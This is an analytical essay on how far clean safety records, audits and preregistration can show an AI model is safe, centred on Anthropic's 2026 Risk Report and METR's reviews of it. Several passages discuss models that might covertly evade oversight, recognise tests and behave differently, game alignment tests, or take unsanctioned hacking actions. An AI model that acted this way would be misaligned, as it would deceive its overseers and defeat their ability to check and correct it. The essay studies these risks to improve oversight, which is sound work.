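| Detection probability (d) | Upper bound on the failure rate |
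|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0.03% | 100% |

If nobody knows d, the probability that a failure is caught, the record puts no upper bound on the failure rate, because it could have come from a system that failed every time and was almost never caught. Running more trials doesn't solve this, because a record a hundred times longer gives the same bound if d is a hundred times smaller.

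For part of a record, d can be zero. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that these filters were off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months ending in April 2026. A count of requests caught by the filters would have included none from those chats, whatever the contractors had asked.

A developer who estimates d by planting artificial failures has to allow for chance. If reviewers find 15 of 20, d could plausibly be as low as 54%. Using 54% raises the bound for 10,000 clean trials from 0.03% to about 0.06%. The developer can be only 90% confident in this figure, because it combines two limits that each have a 5% chance of being wrong. If the real failures are harder to spot than the planted ones, the bound is still too low.

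Detecting every failure does not make a record reliable evidence of safety if the developer chose the trials based on their results, as with the 64 surviving model versions in the earlier example.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur also uses a likelihood ratio to calculate how much a clean result should shift a reader's beliefs. The ratio is the probability of a clean result if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is safer. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 0.1 means the reader should divide the odds that the model is risky by ten.

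Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. The riskier model has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and the safer one has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.59 / 0.77, or 0.77. If the model gives no harmful answers, a reader who began with even odds should still think there is a 44% chance that it is the riskier one.

The same test is much more informative about common harms. If the model's harm rate is either one in 100 or one in 200, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.07, and a reader who gave the higher rate a 50% probability should lower it to 7%. In each row of the table, the lower rate is half the higher one.

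| Harm rate of the riskier model | Its chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio | Prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 | Prompts needed for a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.01 (unsafe to safe) to approve release. The largest of the eight public tests that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to reach that ratio for harms that occur once in 100 prompts but not for those that occur once in 1,000.

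Kaur correctly concludes that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure when the riskier model's harm rate is above about 0.13%. This is easy to misread, because a single failure counts against the tested model only when that rate is below about 0.27%. At a rate of 1%, the riskier model would produce about five failures on average and the safer one between two and three, so a test with one failure would also favour the safer model, though less strongly than a clean result.

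Poor detection can make a clean result much weaker evidence. If the grading software detects only one in ten harmful answers, true rates of 1% and 0.5% appear as 0.1% and 0.05%. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on 520 prompts then rises from 0.07 to 0.77.

Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a team would break through the safeguards of an unsafe model 90% of the time and those of a safe model 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the likelihood ratio for an unsafe model versus a safe one is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. But the team's failure would not be evidence of safety if the team would also break through a safe model's safeguards 90% of the time.

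A developer needs to know how often testers succeed against a model known to have the dangerous ability (a positive control). Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this success rate. The rate could also be misleading if the model under test detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

Test prompts may also differ from the prompts a model will get in use. Kaur compared two public tests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the messages. This is partly by design, since the tests imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks against which to check the imitation. Without such a check, a clean result supports a bound only for prompts like those in the test.

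### Very high reliability

Engineers of aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing alone cannot confirm that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a common requirement for critical flight systems. By the rule of three, confirming it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

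They also showed how weak a forecast a clean record provides. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and an observer initially considered every possible rate equally likely. Then

chance of no failure in the next s hours = t / (t + s)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, an observer relying on this record alone can be 99.9% confident that it will run for another hour without failure, but only 50% confident for the next 1,000 hours and 9% for the next 10,000. An observer can justify more confidence only with other evidence, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

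Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made a similar calculation for automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its vehicles were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, just short of that total. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo also changed its software repeatedly over the miles it had driven.

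For some AI risks, each model counts as one trial. If a training process occasionally produces a model that secretly works against its developer, a billion good conversations with one model are little evidence about the next. A developer that has made 20 models and seen no such case can be 95% confident only that the process produces this fault in less than 14% of models. If the developer would have noticed the fault in only half of the affected models, the bound rises to 28%.

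### Experience with earlier models in Anthropic's report

The most detailed recent example of such an argument is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August. One part, mainly about Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, examines whether a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with those systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that later contributes to great harm. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It attributed the change to its models' recent hacking incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

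Anthropic's case has eight numbered claims. The experience with earlier models supports Claim 3, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Misalignment is pervasive if it affects a model's behaviour across many situations, and unknown if nobody has noticed it. Claim 3 has four supports, which Anthropic worded with different degrees of confidence.

| Evidence for Claim 3 | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment on this evidence |
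|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to make models misbehave | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

The argument from earlier models is that the new models are unlikely to have severe pervasive misalignment, because Anthropic trained the earlier ones in similar ways and saw none, and it would probably have noticed any. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February had already listed experience with prior models as support.

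Anthropic's Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around its oversight. Anthropic uses this claim to support the premise that it would have noticed failures. In the formula, Claim 1 is a reason to think that d is not small for failures a model would try to hide. The experience with earlier models and the alignment tests both depend on Claim 1.

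Because the four supports share this premise, they are weaker together than they look. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that each of two checks would miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, passing both checks lowers the chance to 0.4%. If every misaligned model that passes one check also passes the other, the chance falls only to 2.2%. Using more than one kind of check is still better than using one, but the reader needs to know how often the checks would fail together.

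Anthropic itself lists four limitations. Its models might hide their behaviour better than it believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or be misaligned only in particular situations that are hard to find. Each of these would lower d. The fourth is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case even a perfect record for smaller models would be a poor guide to larger ones.

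The record of earlier models turned out to be incomplete. When Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low in February, its records did not include a January hacking incident involving an early version of the model. Anthropic did not find the incident until August. The model had not hidden anything, so d can be low for ordinary reasons even if Claim 1 is true.

Anthropic also made its August case before it had studied some of the most worrying evidence about Mythos 5. AISI had reported the model's unsanctioned actions on August 4. On September 9, Anthropic was still planning to assess the transcripts, and it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23. None of these incidents proves that a model has severe pervasive misalignment, so they do not refute Claim 3, but they are a reason to give less weight to Anthropic not having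 seen any such misalignment.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

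They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version therefore had reason to overestimate d, on which much of the argument depends.

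METR's reason for agreeing makes the record of earlier models less useful as a forecast. The rate of harm is the rate at which models attempt something harmful, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose earlier models caused no harm in 10,000 opportunities but would have succeeded in only 1% of attempts. By the rule of three, they caused harm in less than 0.03% of opportunities, so they could have attempted it in as many as 3% of them. If a more capable model attempts harm at that rate and succeeds half the time, it will cause harm in 1.5% of opportunities, 50 times the old bound.

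The developer can avoid this problem by counting failed attempts, if it notices them. Incidents that did little damage, such as Claude's break-ins, are therefore useful evidence of what models attempt before they are capable enough to do something worse.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model's abilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at the frontier of the field. That judgement relied partly on trends across earlier models and on information from Anthropic, so past performance also helped support the claim about ability.

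### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

The August report also covers AI that speeds up AI research. Since February, Anthropic had changed its warning threshold to twice the pace of progress before AI began to help. According to SiliconANGLE, the public report stated, with less confidence than before, that the models had not reached this threshold. They therefore did not trigger additional safeguards, according to a news story on the trading platform Webull. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was twice as fast.

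No one can observe this quantity directly, because it depends on how fast the research would have gone without AI. In February, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether its models could automate research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its size, wording and coarse answer options, and because earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all answered no, up to 17% of all staff might answer yes, according to the exact equation behind the rule of three.

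METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. This changed the total only slightly, but it treated missing data as support for the company's conclusion. METR also objected that the February argument overlooked the danger that research could speed up greatly before AI could fully automate it. A threshold based on the pace of research addresses that danger more directly.

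In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models available on July 15 had already crossed the August threshold. This meant that the pace might have doubled, although the public had read that it had not. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It had seen a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data.

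The two positions are compatible. Suppose Anthropic's best estimate was that research was 1.8 times as fast, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. It would then be true both that Anthropic did not believe the pace had doubled and that a doubling was plausible, as METR said. Readers given the estimate and range would understand both statements, but saying only that the models had not reached the threshold would mislead them about how close the models were.

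The public can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Publishing all of it might not have produced a clear answer, because both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

### Confirmation bias

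People who write safety cases usually know what conclusion they want before they gather the evidence. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She recommended that engineers instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

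The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is one of the best-known examples. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case, which contractors had recently completed, left about 40% of the identified hazards open. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The faults that probably caused the fire had been in the design for decades. This record was evidence that such fires were rare, but it discouraged people from looking for the faults that made one possible.

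Anthropic's report has some features that could encourage the same bias. Mowshowitz complained that the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment argument. This may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it adds little assurance on the main question, because a covertly misaligned model could write a reassuring review. However, Anthropic raised its risk rating after the hacking incidents, which a company looking only for supporting evidence would not have done. It had previously called the risk very low, both in February and in the 2025 report by Bowman and colleagues.

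Defenders of safety cases reply that a structured argument makes its weaknesses easier to find. This is a good reply in Anthropic's case, because the company set out its claims separately. A critic can see that the argument from earlier models depends on Claim 1, and METR could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the reasoning. A model card that listed test scores and then called the model safe would give critics much less to examine.

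The structure helps less when the claims are vague. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims are a partial exception, but it is hard to say what observation would refute the claim that something is "somewhat unlikely". Cotra adds that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to game the tests.

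Even simple results often lack the numbers needed for the calculations above. Kaur checked nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. It came from the Claude 2 model card, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers could calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per answer.

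## What independent auditors can correct

An outside auditor with access to a developer's files could supply many of the numbers that public documents lack. To correct a selection effect, though, the auditor has to check the files for results that were left out of the published record, as well as check that the published figures are accurate. Financial auditors similarly find invented sales by starting from the accounts and looking for the invoices, but find hidden debts by starting from the bills and looking for them in the accounts.

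### Four steps towards a complete record

In the earlier example, a company had 1,000 cases and published 960, leaving out 40 of its 50 failures. Checking the published entries would find no errors, so an auditor should first get the full list of cases, including withdrawn models, unreported tests and unfinished runs. Comparing that list with the published record would show that 40 cases were missing, and reading those cases would show that they were all failures.

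The developer wrote that list, so the second step is to check it against records the developer can't easily edit, such as a cloud provider's bills or outside testers' logs. If the provider billed for 50,000 hours of computing on tests and the listed runs account for 46,000, the auditor has to ask about the other 8%. This step can also reveal unintentional omissions. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while gathering transcripts for METR, in a batch its own search had missed.

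Third, the auditor draws a random sample and judges the outcomes independently, because some recorded successes may be failures that nobody noticed. If a sample of 100 cases from the full list contained five failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 1.6% to 11.3%. This interval is wide, but it excludes the published rate of 1%. Because they were chosen at random, these 100 cases are better evidence than the 960 the company chose.

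A simple random sample will usually miss rare failures, so the auditor may want to read a larger share of the riskier runs. To correct for this, the auditor divides the failures found in each group by the share of that group in the sample:

estimated failures = sum over groups of (failures found / share of the group sampled)

Suppose 1,000 runs had internet access and 100,000 did not. An auditor reads half of the first group and finds six failures, then reads one in a hundred of the second group and finds one. The estimated total is 6 / 0.5 + 1 / 0.01 = 112 failures. Because 100 of those come from one observed failure, the auditor should report the two groups separately.

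The last step is to report what the developer refused to provide. If an auditor asks for 200 transcripts, receives 190 and finds four failures, the failure rate is 2.1% among the transcripts received but could be anywhere from 2% to 7% among all those requested. The developer may have had a good reason to withhold the other ten, but readers still need the wider range.

| What the auditor does | Selection it corrects | What it can still miss |
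|---|---|---|
| Gets the full list of models, tests and runs | Choosing the best of several scores; survivorship bias; leaving out unsettled cases | Tests that nobody ran |
| Reconciles the list with outside records | Forgotten or deleted runs; a flattering denominator | Activity that left no trace elsewhere |
| Draws and judges its own sample | Low detection probability; lenient rules on what counts; agents' selective summaries | Very rare failures, and ones that reviewers can't recognise |
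| Reports what it was refused | Selection by the developer during the audit | Evidence the auditor didn't know to request |

### Audits that companies can leave

Audits can also drop out of the public record. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside four companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participant could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in the report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew.

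Suppose 20 companies agree to audits, and five of the audits go badly. If four of those five companies withdraw silently, the public will see 16 audits, including one that went badly. The apparent share of bad results will be 6% instead of 25%, even if the auditor reports every remaining case honestly.

The companies in the pilot could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details are missing without a note. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, and they received a draft only a week before publication. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

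METR was also selective, sometimes leaving out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment and trying not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. Dropping weak claims is normally good practice, but the report would be biased if METR had kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies.

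Companies can also fix faults before an audit comes out. The final version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, down from 17 and six in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. Reviews are meant to prompt such improvements, but without the earlier counts, readers would have overestimated the quality of Anthropic's analysis before METR's review.

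### What METR may disclose

METR's terms have varied from one project to the next.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR disclosed about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Withdraw silently; redact or anonymise its own information | Only those it judged highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic made none |
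| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic had the right to stop the whole review in October but did not change any of its conclusions. In November, it had a narrower right and used it heavily. Readers who knew only the contracts might have expected Anthropic to intervene more in October than in November.

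For that reason, METR's right to describe the redactions matters. In the November assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

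In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. It found the redactions justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a summary of the withheld evidence on how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was than an earlier model. An auditor's opinion is useful because readers can't compare the redacted and unredacted versions themselves, but they have to trust the auditor's judgement too.

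### The assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR's November assessment is the best recent example of what an auditor with good access can and can't correct. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

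Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR had access to unreleased models and could place them on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic staff got access to each (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could explain the results as a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with no lasting change of pace. That explanation is much harder to defend once the internal models are included. Adding the newest of these raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times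 to 1.9 times.

Other uncertainties remained even with a fuller list of models. The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

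METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic stated in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's leading indicators.

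An auditor checking only for accuracy would have passed the public statement, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR could not have reached this conclusion from the public report alone.

### Reasons for the redactions

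Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the removed material was commercially sensitive. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

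The reason is plausible, but redacting on this basis could bias the remaining evidence. A method that makes research twice as fast is more useful to a rival than one that changes nothing, so Anthropic would have more reason to redact evidence of acceleration than evidence against it. If so, the public evidence makes the acceleration look weaker than it was. Mowshowitz similarly inferred that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, but this remains a guess because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

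Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety practices that work, and scientists outside the industry could form their own views. Publishing the evidence would also make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly one.

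Cotra and Anthropic both expect competitors to learn from what an evaluator publishes. Cotra wants them to learn how to make AI safer, while Anthropic fears they will learn how to build it faster. These views therefore conflict most over evidence about research speed. They should conflict much less over the number of incidents, the share of logs searched or the number of versions withdrawn, because those figures would give a rival little help.

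Someone could also check the redacted evidence without it being made public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests publishing a summary or redacted version of each audit and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. Either route would let a second reader check whether the auditor's conclusions follow from the evidence, although only a regulator or Congress would be independent of the company.

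### Access like an employee's

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access to its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic may still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

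Being able to search a company's systems could help an auditor find evidence they don't know to request. If the developer filed a hacking test under another name, a request for "all hacking tests" will miss it, but an auditor searching the systems may come across it. For the research-speed assessment, METR relied on records and interviews, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

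Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

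METR's later publications partly answer this criticism. In October it found Anthropic's evidence on misalignment inadequate, and in November it reported that the company had understated its acceleration. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish either finding. But METR has admitted to not publishing some of its criticisms. The point about authority also remains valid, since Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and METR has no legal power to keep it.

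### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how auditors are affected by depending on the companies they audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to submit regular environmental audits and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

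The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the new system and left the rest on the old one. Under the new system, they chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated a random selection of the measurements to check the auditor's work. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

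Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust), but 59% did in repeat measurements. The auditors had therefore reported at most about one violation in eight, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

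Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their reporting depended on who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work, so dishonest auditors alone do not explain the old system's failure.

This experiment is weaker evidence about AI audits. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the overall result can't establish how much each change mattered. An inspector can check an audit by measuring the same chimney again, but no comparable instrument measures the risk that a model will misbehave. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of factories and many interchangeable auditors than with a handful of AI companies and very few qualified evaluators. The factories also couldn't leave the scheme silently, because the state required the audits.

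METR also differs from a paid pollution auditor. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. It depends mainly on companies to give it access, and a central pool of money would not change that. The equivalent reform would be a regulator that decides which evaluators get access and could penalise companies that refuse it.

Checking the auditor's work is probably the easiest part to copy. A second team could examine a random tenth of the transcripts the first team read, or the developer could plant artificial incidents without telling either team. Brundage and colleagues propose a related "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

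### Assurance levels

Auditors with very different access can all say they have reviewed a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell these auditors' conclusions apart.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; heavy reliance on information from the company | Starting point for all advanced AI |
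| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole organisation | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

How much an auditor relies on the company's statements largely determines which selection effects the auditor can correct. An auditor who has to accept the developer's list of tests can't complete even the first two steps above. An audit of the whole organisation also covers models that the company uses only internally, which an audit of a single released product would miss.

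Auditors cannot yet rule out that a developer is deceiving them in some important way, but they can make deception harder. To hide a set of tests, a developer would have to keep its test list, bills and staff's answers consistent with one another. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a new release or a serious incident.

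Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but would also benefit if it became compulsory. The safeguards they propose would restrict auditors as well as developers, and include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

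### Audit cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that every audit come with a description of how it was done. The audit card covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. It also gives the auditors' assumptions, limitations and reasons for their choices.

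One study used a reporting format to score 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside bodies. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 points for how thoroughly it covered each topic. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors had evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of auditors. Seventeen reports, including all seven from the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AISI, had nothing on selection and payment.

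The scores measure disclosure, not quality. An auditor could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed its work, while one that did excellent work but disclosed nothing could score zero. The scores are also a poor guide to current practice because the newest report dates from February 2025. METR's recent statements about its access, funding and redactions would probably earn it more points today.

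An audit card would let readers see whether an auditor had followed the four steps above, but only if it also recorded requests that the company refused. It can't solve the problem of silent withdrawal, because an audit that is never published has no card. Solving that problem would take a public register that lists audits when they begin, like the registers of clinical trials.

### The White House accord

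Demand for auditors is likely to rise. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

If each company chooses and pays its own auditor and sets the terms of the audit, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. A company might reasonably pick an auditor it already knows, and that auditor might then be reluctant to risk losing the client.

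Staff time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to good audits. METR's research-speed assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Repeating it every three months at six companies like Anthropic would take about 13 full-time staff. That is a small number for companies of this size, but those staff would cover only one question, and auditing incidents or safety tests would take more people.

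Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong but hold no shares in the company they evaluate. They may be hard to find, because many people with this expertise may have acquired it at an AI company, and some will still own its shares or hope to work there again. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

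Because AI experts are scarce, auditors could leave routine checks to people who don't know much about AI. An ordinary accounting firm can check a list of test runs against a cloud provider's bills, and a statistician can draw the sample of transcripts to review. The specialists could then spend their time reading those transcripts and deciding which tests the developer should have run but didn't.

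## Preregistration and complete registers

With preregistration, a developer records which tests it will run, and how it will judge them, before it knows the results. If it later leaves a test out of its model card, anyone can find the omission by comparing the card with the earlier record. Without that record, an auditor who arrives after the tests are over has to reconstruct which ones the developer ran. Medicine has required something similar for about two decades, and psychologists have tried it voluntarily, so there is evidence on what preregistration corrects.

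### One plan or a full list

Preregistering a test stops the developer from quietly changing it after seeing the result, but not from choosing which tests to report. Suppose a developer privately registers plans for ten tests, and an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each one by luck. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it does, the developer can publish that test's plan, with a genuine date stamp, and never mention the other nine. Readers can catch this only if they have a complete register, a public list of every test the developer planned, which would show nine entries without results.

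A register also makes it harder for developers to hide bad results by staying silent. In Dye's model, silence works because readers cannot tell whether a silent developer ran the test. Once a registered test is overdue, it is much less plausible that the developer never ran it, and readers can reasonably suspect that the result was bad. But a developer worried about a particular test can leave it off the register, unless someone else decides which tests must be included.

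### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a nearly complete register of drug trials. It sees the plans before the trials begin, and companies must give it the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to win approval for a new drug. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner's research group compared the FDA's files with what medical journals published about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

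| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) seemed positive. The FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials positive, and 73% of the published ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and favourable descriptions of the published trials raised it to 94%. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit papers or journals had rejected them.

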